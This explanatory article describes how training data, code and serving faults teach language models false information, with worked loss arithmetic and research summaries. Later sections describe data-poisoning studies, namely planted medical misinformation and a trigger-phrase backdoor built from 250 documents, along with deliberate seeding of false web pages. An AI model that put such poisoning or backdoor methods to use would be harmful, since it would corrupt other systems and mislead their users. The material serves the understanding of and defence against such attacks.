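# How faults in training data, training code and configuration teach language models false information

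## What does it mean for a language model to learn something false?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name "DEEPSEEK", which a modern model may split into D, EEP, SEE and K. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

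A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns incoming text into probabilities for the next token. Developers normally use a training program to set the weights rather than writing facts into them by hand. The program compares the model's predictions with real text, token by token, and adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. The model learns both true and false information through this process.

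### The stages, and what can go wrong at each

Developers start work on a model by copying web pages, books, forum posts and computer code into one enormous body of text, called the corpus. The corpus includes whatever was false in those sources, plus new errors such as a figure that scanning software misread. Cleaning programs then strip out menus and advertisements, remove duplicates and discard pages that look like junk. A badly written cleaning program can make a true page false, for instance by dropping a minus sign or shifting one column of a table down a row.

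Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each token in the corpus from the tokens before it. A fault in the training code at this stage can make the model learn from text that nobody wrote, for example by pairing each question with the next question's answer.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further, in what is usually called post-training. In fine-tuning, the model is trained to imitate a smaller, chosen set of examples, including any wrong answers their writers gave. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Of the three training stages, only reinforcement learning has an obvious place to check whether an answer is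 true, but a grader that marks a false answer as correct teaches the model that answer.

After that, the weights stay fixed and the company runs the model for its users. Software computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Often it also fetches web pages and places them in the prompt, the text the model responds to. At this stage, a bug can spoil a correct prediction or a fetched page can supply a falsehood without changing the weights.

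### One false sentence in the calculation

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". (The capital is Canberra.) The model has processed the text as far as "is" and gives the token "Sydney" a probability of 0.02. Training needs a single number for how badly that prediction went. This number is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

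loss = −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91

A probability of 1 would have given a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

The training program now has to find out which way to move the weights. Inside the model every token in the vocabulary has a score, *s*, and the model turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total:

p(Sydney) = exp(s(Sydney)) / Σ exp(s)

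Put this into the loss and it becomes −s(Sydney) + ln Σ exp(s). The gradient is the slope of that expression, or how fast the loss changes as the score changes. For Sydney's own score it comes out as

gradient = p(Sydney) − 1 = 0.02 − 1 = −0.98

The minus sign means that a higher score would lower the loss. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes Sydney's score up. The push is nearly the largest the formula allows, because the gradient can never go below −1. For every other token, the gradient is that token's probability. If the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.70, Canberra's gradient is +0.70 and its score goes down. The true answer is pushed down the most because the model had given it the highest probability. The program then traces these gradients back through the network, works out how much each weight contributed, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that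 lowers the loss.

If the corpus sentence instead ends in "Canberra", and a worse-informed model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.02, the loss is −ln 0.02, or 3.91, and the gradient on Canberra's score is 0.02 − 1, or −0.98. These numbers are the same as before because the formula uses only the probability of the token that came next, regardless of whether the sentence is true.

If many such steps on the false sentence raise Sydney's probability to 0.9, its score must have risen by about 6.1 relative to the alternatives. The loss is then −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the gradient has shrunk to −0.10. Measured by the loss, the model's prediction has gone from bad to nearly perfect, and training on another copy of the sentence would barely change it.

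For pretraining as a whole, the quantity that training tries to reduce is the average of this same loss over text drawn from the corpus, as Kalai and colleagues set it out. A model reaches the lowest possible average by matching the corpus's own proportions, errors included. They treat the copying of factual errors as so plain a case of "garbage in, garbage out" that they give it no formal analysis, and they add that post-training reduces some of it, common misconceptions for example. (Clean text would not be a complete cure, since the same paper proves that even an error-free corpus leaves a model producing some errors.)

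### From a likely word to a belief

A model can learn to give "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 after one particular string of words without learning that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented names for countries and cities and gave each city an animal it was famous for, so that no model could have seen the facts before. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. They fine-tuned three models on plain statements of these facts, with ten wordings for each fact. One of the models, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, then answered every direct question correctly, but it answered only 38.8% of the questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. The models also gave the right city about the same probability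 after "the capital city is not" as after "the capital city is".

The researchers also tried passages that gave each fact only indirectly. For example, a passage assigns colours to several cities, including green to Copperton, and then states that the capital of Andoria is green. A model trained on these passages instead of the plain statements scored 92.5% on two-fact questions. So the plain statements had mostly taught the model which words appear together, while the indirect passages had taught it something it could use. The experiment used only twenty pairs of made-up facts, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretraining may work better because it presents common facts in so many variations. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer too much from a single wrong completion.

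A learned falsehood is a false claim that training has stored in the weights, so that the model states or uses it across differently worded questions. A model "believes" a claim, whether true or false, if it uses the claim consistently across questions and tasks. This definition doesn't assume that the model has experiences. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses "believes" in much the same way, to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the claim.

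An example of what such use looks like comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a model on documents that gave the usual temperature for baking a cake as 450 °F, when the real figure is 350 °F. Their tests included tasks that never ask for the temperature outright: code for a smart oven, a web page with a recipe, an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Across most of the false facts they tried in this way, the model went on to work from the false version. (How deep such beliefs go is a separate matter, with tests of its own.)

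The word "belief" is useful for describing a language model only if the model's answers are consistent enough with one another. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by asking a range of models sixteen differently framed questions about every case in three sets of 500: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They then checked whether a single number per case, representing a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked pairs of responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. It did much worse for weaker models. The cases required judgement under uncertainty rather than recall of stored facts, so the result supports using the word "belief" more than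 it supports any claim about what a model has stored about Australian geography.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets a stricter standard, requiring a representation inside the model that meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Consistent use is easier to check because it requires only the model's answers and actions, and it is enough to distinguish a learned falsehood from a stray wrong word.

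### Four causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The error could have arisen in at least four ways, and the user can't tell which from the wording of the answer.

If a model's weights hold a learned falsehood, the error also appears in its responses on related topics. For example, a model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital also puts the national parliament there and sends an imaginary ambassador there, even in a fresh conversation with nothing else in the prompt.

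A model may also give a false answer because its weights hold nothing useful on the point and it guesses. This is unlikely in the Australia example but common for obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Answers that vary this much show that the model is guessing. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that it has learned something, since a model can make the same guess every time. The popular word "hallucination" covers any confident false output, whether it comes from a learned falsehood or a guess, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

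The falsehood may also have come from the prompt or from a page that the software fetched. The best-known possible example is Google's advice to put glue on pizza. In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, machine-written summaries above its search results, to all its users in the United States. One of these summaries recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced the idea to an eleven-year-old Reddit comment. Digital Trends found the same comment and judged it a clear joke.

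A comment that old could also have been in the model's training corpus, so this evidence alone doesn't settle where the advice came from. Google's blog post about the affair, *AI Overviews* (2024), says that the feature draws on web rankings as well as training data, that it was designed to show only information backed up by top search results, and that in cases like the glue it had featured "troll-y" content from forums. Google is not a neutral source on its own mistake, but there is other evidence. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) says that a few weeks later the news site The Verge reported that the advice had returned, this time with a citation to a Business Insider article about the original error. An article that new could easily have reached a summary through search but hardly through training, so the glue advice almost certainly came from retrieved pages.

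In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain produced the same effect on purpose. He published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place, on his own little-visited website. ChatGPT and Google were repeating it within 24 hours, as he recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* (2026). A day is far too short to train a large model on a new page.

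Models often mention this kind of source in their answers. When Sutradhar and Roger placed a false fact in a labelled part of the prompt, an ordinary small model that went along with the fact almost always named the prompt as its source. Training can change this. They fine-tuned the model on documents about ten thousand false facts, placing each document's fact in the prompt before it. The share of simple questions on which the model acted on a new false fact without mentioning the prompt then rose from 0.09 to 0.86. Emptying the prompt, switching off web search and asking again is safer than relying on the model to name its source. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in belief by a similar comparison, between a model's answers and actions with an empty context and those it gives once text has accumulated there.

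Finally, the weights may be fine and the software that runs them faulty. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described several such faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A misconfiguration that went live on 25 August 2025 occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that had no business in the reply, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. A separate bug, in the software that translates code for the company's chips, could make the most probable token drop out of consideration altogether. Apply that to the Australian case. A model gives Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.05, the bug removes Canberra, and the user may well read "Sydney" although the weights favour the right answer eighteen to one. (This is an extrapolation from how the bug worked; the symptoms that Anthropic lists are mostly gibberish and broken code.)

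Anthropic's engineers fixed these faults by rolling back changes and correcting the code around the model, without changing the weights. The faults had been hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A model's guesses also vary this way, but they occur mostly on questions where the weights store little relevant information, whereas a fault in the serving software can spoil an answer that the model would otherwise get right every time.

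## Why does training keep some errors and discard others?

The loss calculation for "Sydney" involved one sentence, but in a real corpus many documents mention the same fact, and some of them disagree. What the model learns depends on how often the right answer appears and on whether the wrong answers agree with one another.

Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, and 80 documents in a corpus give the year. Forty give 1931, and the other forty are split evenly among 1913, 1934, 1937 and 1981. A model that reproduces these proportions gives 1931 a probability of 50% and each wrong year 12.5%, so the right answer is four times as likely as any other even though half the documents are wrong.

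Now suppose that all forty wrong documents have 1913 because their writers copied the same misprint. The model gives each of the two years a probability of 50%. If one of the other forty writers had also copied the misprint, the count would be 41 to 39, and 1913 would be the model's most probable answer.

The loss does not favour the correct year, 1931, when half the documents give 1931 and half give 1913. A model that assigns 50% to each year has an average loss on these documents of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it assigned 90% to 1931 and 10% to 1913, its average loss would rise to half of −ln 0.9 plus half of −ln 0.1, or 1.20.

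The four scattered years are random errors, which differ unpredictably from one another. The copied misprint is a coherent error, which repeats a single claim or follows a single rule. The model still gives random errors some probability. Software that always picks the most probable year would answer 1931 every time, but software that picks at random according to the probabilities would give a wrong year in half its replies.

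### Learning from mostly wrong labels

The same arithmetic explains an older result about image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. For every correctly labelled image, they added 100 with random labels. Some random labels were right by chance, so the correct digit received about 11 labels in every 101 and each wrong digit about 10. Their best network still recognised 91% of the test images.

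They then skewed the noise towards particular wrong digits, using 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one.

According to Rolnick and colleagues, random labels roughly cancel out during training and leave a small pull towards the correct label. Because the pull is small, a network needs a lot of data to learn from it. With 10 random labels per clean one, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000.

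Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later proved a general version for certain networks in the limit of unlimited data. Suppose there are *K* possible labels, a label is wrong with probability *p*, and the wrong ones fall evenly on the other *K* − 1. The correct label is then the most common one as long as

1 − p > p / (K − 1), or equivalently p < (K − 1) / K

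In the proof, the share of wrong labels that training can tolerate depends on the number of possible labels. With ten possible labels, the limit is 90%. With two, it is 50%, because every error supports the same false answer.

These results apply only partly to language models. Tests of image classifiers score the top choice from a short list, but a language model can write almost anything and often samples less probable options too.

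### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested language models directly. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its models and corpora are small and artificial, so its results are better evidence about the training procedure than about commercial chatbots, which Krestnikov makes no claims about.

He trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training data, the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 (the right side should be 2x + 15). In another version, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) into ab + c instead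 of ab + ac.

Researchers usually measure a model's preference by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. In the bridge example, this test would count 50% against 12.5% as a win for the truth, although the model had merely copied the corpus. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of every wrong solution his error generator could have produced, about twelve per problem on average, and calculated

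share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong)]

Each problem appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the errors can take.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (weights) gave the correct solution a share of 59.0%, and 59.4% on a second corpus from a different generator. Both shares are about nine points above the correct solution's frequency in the training data, so training did favour the truth. This effect looks much stronger in the usual comparison, where the same model preferred the correct solution to a single wrong one in 87.4% of pairs. A plausible reason for the extra nine points is that correct solutions all follow the same rules of algebra, so learning from one helps the model predict the others, whereas a random error doesn't help it predict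 anything else.

Against the coherent false rules, the correct solution's share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across four model sizes from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. These shares don't show that the models preferred the false rules, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%, close to an even split.

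The smaller models showed no preference for the truth over random errors either. On the main corpus, their shares ranged from 18.6% to 44.1%. These shares are low partly because small models assign some probability to wrong strings that never occurred in training. On a related corpus with no errors, the 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64.1%, while a perfect model would score 100%. Low scores at these sizes are therefore weak evidence about whether a model prefers the truth.

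Changing the proportions separated the two kinds of error further. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency alone would give the correct one 20%, and the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. With a coherent false rule, the smallest model simply followed the majority. It rated the false solution more probable in 72% of pairs when the rule supplied 60% of the corpus, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%. (How many false documents it takes in absolute numbers is a separate question.)

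### Errors the model can predict

A false rule can escape correction even if it gives different kinds of wrong answers. In a further experiment, Krestnikov used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and varied the method for choosing the wrong answers in the corpus. In the key version, each wrong answer was the correct product plus a number from a table of ten, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which entry to add. For example, if the problem is 12 × 13, the deciding digit is 3, and the table entry for 3 is 7, the false answer is 163 instead of 156. These errors look varied across problems, but a model can learn to predict them.

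The results for the 474-million-parameter models were as follows. The neutral value is 50% in every row except the last.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a formula using all the numbers, which no model managed to learn | 54.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
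| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% |

The errors in the second row follow an exact formula, yet the model treated them like random ones because it couldn't learn the formula. Whether an error counts as random therefore depends partly on what the model can learn. A more capable model might learn a pattern of mistakes that a weaker one would average away, but the experiment didn't show this directly, since the results hardly changed between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

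The 43.4% could mean that the model had shifted towards the false system, or that it gave the correct answer less probability and spread the rest over other wrong answers. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the false answer that the rule produced, the correct one still had 65.1%, so the learnable error did damage here without becoming the model's preferred answer.

Predictable mistakes are also the main risk when one model learns from another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels from weaker models, mistakes included, to simulate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The strong models often became more accurate than the weaker models that had labeled their data. They already had much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the labels mainly brought it out.

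A weak teacher's mistakes are rarely random, however. If it always confuses the same two things, a good enough student can learn the confusion as well as the task. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has since put mathematical bounds on the student's error, which depend on how accurate the teacher is and how well its stated probabilities match how often it is right. According to the same analysis, a student trained for too long starts to fit the teacher's errors. This is consistent with Krestnikov's findings, but his models were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge to counter the false rule.

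### The compression explanation and its withdrawal

Krestnikov began with the theory that training discards random errors because they are hard to compress. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, so one can think of training as a search for a short description of the corpus. A few rules of algebra describe all the correct solutions, but the model would have to store each random error separately. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one, so on this theory training should not favor either.

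The theory also predicts that training should reject a false rule more strongly the more the model must store to apply it. The test used false rules with tables of 1, 4, 16 and 64 constants. When the correct answer was compared with only the one false answer in the corpus, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew, as the theory predicted. When every false answer the rule could have given was counted, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, in order of table size. The apparent rise came from models that hadn't learned the table and so divided their probability among many false answers.

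The same thing happened to his main evidence from the first version of the paper. Replacing one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the correct answer's success in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its summed share barely changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false description. He now treats compression as a motivation for the work rather than something he measured, though the paper's title still reflects the older idea.

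The table with a single constant also produced an exception to the main result. Its false rule adds the same number to the first multiplication in every problem, so it is about as coherent as an error can be. Yet the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, with solution lengths matched. The rest of each false solution followed correct arithmetic, which may have helped the true rule, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Coherence therefore makes an error much more likely to survive training, but does not guarantee that it will do as well as the truth.

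To test whether this holds outside mathematics, he made two altered versions of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. One used a single mapping for names, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The other replaced each name with a random name of the same type. He trained models on equal amounts of original and altered text, then tested them on 2,000 new pairs of paragraphs. With the consistent mapping, the models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, which is no better than chance.

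With random names, the models favoured the original in about 70% of pairs. A typical paragraph had eight altered names and an enormous number of possible false versions, so even a model with no preference for the truth would favour the original in nearly every pair. Krestnikov therefore draws no conclusion from the 70% figure.

His result for coherent errors holds up best, because with only one false string, the counting problem that spoiled his other tests can't arise. The result is a reason not to rely on the size of a corpus to correct its mistakes, since errors can agree with each other, as when a scanning program keeps misreading a character in the same way or one website copies a false date from another.

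### What a repeated sentence teaches

A false sentence can appear more often than the true one in training data and still teach the model very little. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals, models could complete a sentence about Andoria but could not reason from the fact. Their explanation is that a model learns which words occur together faster than it learns how the things they name are related. Once the model can predict "Copperton" almost perfectly from the words alone, training does little more to teach it the relation.

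A model can learn false answers from a corpus that contains only true sentences. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models named Toronto instead of Ottawa as the capital of Canada, because "Toronto" and "Canada" appear together so often. Models would probably be prone to the same mistake with Sydney and Australia. Searching such a corpus for the false claim would find nothing to remove.

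Zhang and colleagues also investigated which parts of a model store the two kinds of learning. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. After fine-tuning a model, the researchers returned its weights to their earlier values one layer at a time and checked which abilities disappeared. When a model had learned from plain statements, its answers to direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. Its performance on multiple-choice questions, which need more than word association, depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers.

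They then used this difference to test the explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the plain statements, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers and trained it again on the same text. The reset removed most of the word associations, so the loss rose and the lower layers had something left to learn. Accuracy on questions that combined two facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lower layers from the start did not produce a similar gain, probably because the word associations then formed in those layers too.

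The finding is relevant to false claims because errors enter a corpus in different ways. A misprint in one stock sentence, copied thousands of times, may teach the model little more than a wrong completion. A false claim that many writers have used in arguments, comparisons and instructions gives the model more to learn from. In a test with real facts recently added to Wikipedia, indirect passages again led to better results than plain ones. Llama 3 8B answered 74.6% of multi-step questions correctly after training on indirect passages and 61.3% after training on plain ones. However, all of these experiments used fine-tuning, not pretraining.

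### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

A person who reads one date in an encyclopaedia and another on an anonymous message board usually believes the encyclopaedia, but the loss formula treats both sources the same way. Reliable text could still have more influence on a model if learning from it helps the model predict other documents in the corpus.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this possibility with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned the model in two stages:

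1. The model learned from definitions of the aliases and, in separate documents, questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings. After the first string, the definition always fitted the answers: xyz was Cleopatra, and xyz had been a queen. After the second string, it never did.
2. The model learned new definitions for new aliases, with the same two strings in front but no questions or answers to show which definitions were right.

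The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. Its answers fitted the definitions marked with the reliable string more often than the others, although it had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. Nobody had told it what the strings meant. The first stage of training had changed how much the model used later text to answer questions, which is what "trust" means here.

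This becomes a problem when a good source makes a mistake. In one variation, Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached the reliable string to false definitions 5% of the time and the unreliable string to true definitions 5% of the time. The model then made more use of the false definitions with the reliable string than of the true definitions with the unreliable one. By the same mechanism, an error in a normally accurate reference work might do more harm than the same error on a message board.

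The effect was small, and it mostly disappeared when the person's name came before the alias in the definition. On direct questions about who an alias was, definitions with a completely new string did better than those with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The experiments used only artificial data. Even if the effect does occur in ordinary pretraining, a source counts as reliable when it agrees with the rest of the corpus. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent.

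A label for the source can also help a model find useful facts among useless ones. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much information a model could store from biographies of invented people, which gave details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk that made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. The junk was drawn from biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared in training. The model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, although each of those facts still appeared 100 times.

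Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2. When each fact appeared 300 times instead of 100, the loss disappeared. The model had no advance information about what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and they suggest putting the domain name before the text of every web page.

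The junk in this experiment was random information that didn't contradict the useful biographies. The experiment shows how junk can crowd out facts and leave a model guessing, but it doesn't test whether a source label protects the model from falsehoods. The useful biographies differed from the junk because their facts were repeated many times, which would also be true of a website that repeated the same false claims hundreds of times. The results include a mild version of this problem. When the other seven-eighths of the text constantly repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as before and also had ample opportunity to learn the repeated ones.

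In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels on real web text. They placed each document's domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then omitted the names for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way reached the same average test score as one trained normally on 50% more text.

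The evidence that source labels improve truthfulness is weaker. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 with labels. Ordinary training on the larger amount of text scored 37.8, so most of the gain was available without labels, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. The method still worked when they replaced the domain names with meaningless codes, so the model doesn't need to know that a name belongs to an encyclopaedia. They concluded that the labels mainly help by grouping documents from the same source.

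Once a model has learned these groups, a user can invoke them in a prompt. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia website before a set of common-sense questions, their model answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 53.6% when they used the address of the message board 4chan. The difference is consistent with the model having learned to associate different sites with different kinds of answer, and it suggests that a model may repeat a falsehood common on one site more often in some contexts than in others.

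Other studies of such labels from the same year had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model given full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the results of ordinary training on 100 billion. Scores for each document's educational quality made no noticeable difference to training speed, even though they come closer to a judgement about what is worth learning. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text from formal grammars and found that source labels made models worse at some tasks. Models that had relied on the labels were less able to identify the kind of text from a short passage.

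Models also don't reliably discount a bad source when the prompt names it. In one task from *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise a topic from two sources and ignore the untrustworthy one. When the reliable source was Reuters and the other was an unknown outlet, the outlet's claims affected 43.1% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24.0% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judged by another model. Both are older models now, and the test concerns text in the prompt rather than in the corpus. But the prompt included the sources' names and an explicit instruction about which to ignore, whereas ordinary pretraining provides no such instruction.

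## How many wrong examples does it take, and how long does a false fact last?

Researchers often report bad data as a percentage of the whole corpus, which is easy to calculate but can mislead, because most of a corpus has nothing to do with any particular fact. The number of documents that make the false claim often matters more, as does its ratio to the number of correct documents on the same point.

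Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion give the wrong opening year for a bridge. They are a large majority of the documents that give a year if the bridge is obscure and only 200 give the right one, but they may be a tiny minority if the bridge is famous. Their share also falls if developers collect a corpus 20 times as large that contains more correct documents but no more false ones.

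| Documents in the corpus | False documents | Correct documents on the same point | False share of the corpus | False share on the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 200 | 0.0001% | 83% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.0001% | 0.5% |
| 20 billion | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.000005% | 20% |

Experiments seem to disagree about how many false examples it takes to teach a model something false. In some, a few hundred documents in a huge corpus were enough, while others needed half of a fine-tuning set. Much of the disagreement can be explained by how much correct text contradicted the false text. Most of these experiments simulate an attacker who plants false text on purpose, so the numbers may not fully apply to ordinary mistakes.

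### One token in 100,000

For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues trained models on The Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and other text. They first replaced a small part of it with machine-written articles that contradicted accepted medicine. Reviewers then judged whether passages the models wrote on the affected topics could harm a patient.

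In the main runs, models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% came from the false articles. The researchers then tried much smaller amounts on vaccines alone. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, when false articles made up 0.01% of the training data, over 10% of answers contained wrong information, and at 0.001%, over 7% of answers were harmful.

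The last percentage, 0.001%, can still amount to many articles in a large training set. Alber and colleagues also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is about a million tokens. Their false articles averaged 600 tokens, so this comes to roughly 1,700 articles, all about vaccines.

Small models write some harmful medical text even after clean training, so the false articles didn't cause all of the 7% harm rate. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. The prompts also gave the models many chances to write harmful text, since six of the ten used for vaccines were about risks, side effects, dangers or safety.

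So these models had become somewhat more likely to write something harmful about vaccines, but most of their answers were still harmless. This is roughly what we would expect if a model copies the proportions in its training data. According to Kowatek, each of the study's 60 medical topics was mentioned well over 200,000 times on average, so 1,700 false articles would probably be a minority even within their own subject, but a large enough one to affect some answers.

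Alber and colleagues found that the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical models, including MedQA, whose English test set has 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams. Such a test covers the whole of medicine, so a model can learn many false claims about one subject and lose very few marks.

### 250 documents with nothing against them

The best-known result on quantity seems to show that the percentage of bad documents in the training data hardly matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 bad documents into each training set to try to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, and behave normally otherwise.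 Security researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor.

They checked whether it had worked by comparing the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so it is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

With 250 bad documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough to create the backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra clean text made no clear difference.

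Larger models also learn more from each example, which alone could have made up for the extra clean text. To check, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The number of bad documents still determined the result. They found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning, where they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

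None of these experiments taught a model a false fact, which affects the numbers. Ordinary text hardly ever contains a trigger phrase, so when a bad document trains the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, almost no other document counteracts this. The third measure, the false share on the point, is therefore close to 100% in every run, however large the corpus is.

A corpus 20 times as large will also contain many more pages that mention Canberra, so this study doesn't show that 250 pages could teach a large model that Australia's capital is Sydney. The result is a better guide to claims that almost no other document discusses, such as the birthplace of a minor official, although the experiments didn't test those either. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

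### False statements counted against true ones

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied false statements that contradict well-known facts. They further trained eight pretrained models on short statements about capital cities, some of them false, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on the same material with the false capitals corrected.

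After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. (A direct test gives the model a phrase such as "The capital of France is" and checks which of the two cities gets the higher probability.)

For the two smallest models, the training text also contained 465 true statements about each of these countries, so the false statements can be measured by both number and share. With 500 false statements about a country, 52% of the statements about it were false, and the models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000, the share was 68%, and the models preferred the false capital in every case.

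The changeover thus came at about the point where false statements began to outnumber true ones, as it would if the models' answers depended on which statement was more frequent. But two amounts are too few to establish a rule, and these capitals had already appeared many times in the pretraining data. The number of false statements needed to change a model's answer is also not fixed. In single runs with a different set-up, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B adopted all the false capitals they were tested on after only 128 statements each.

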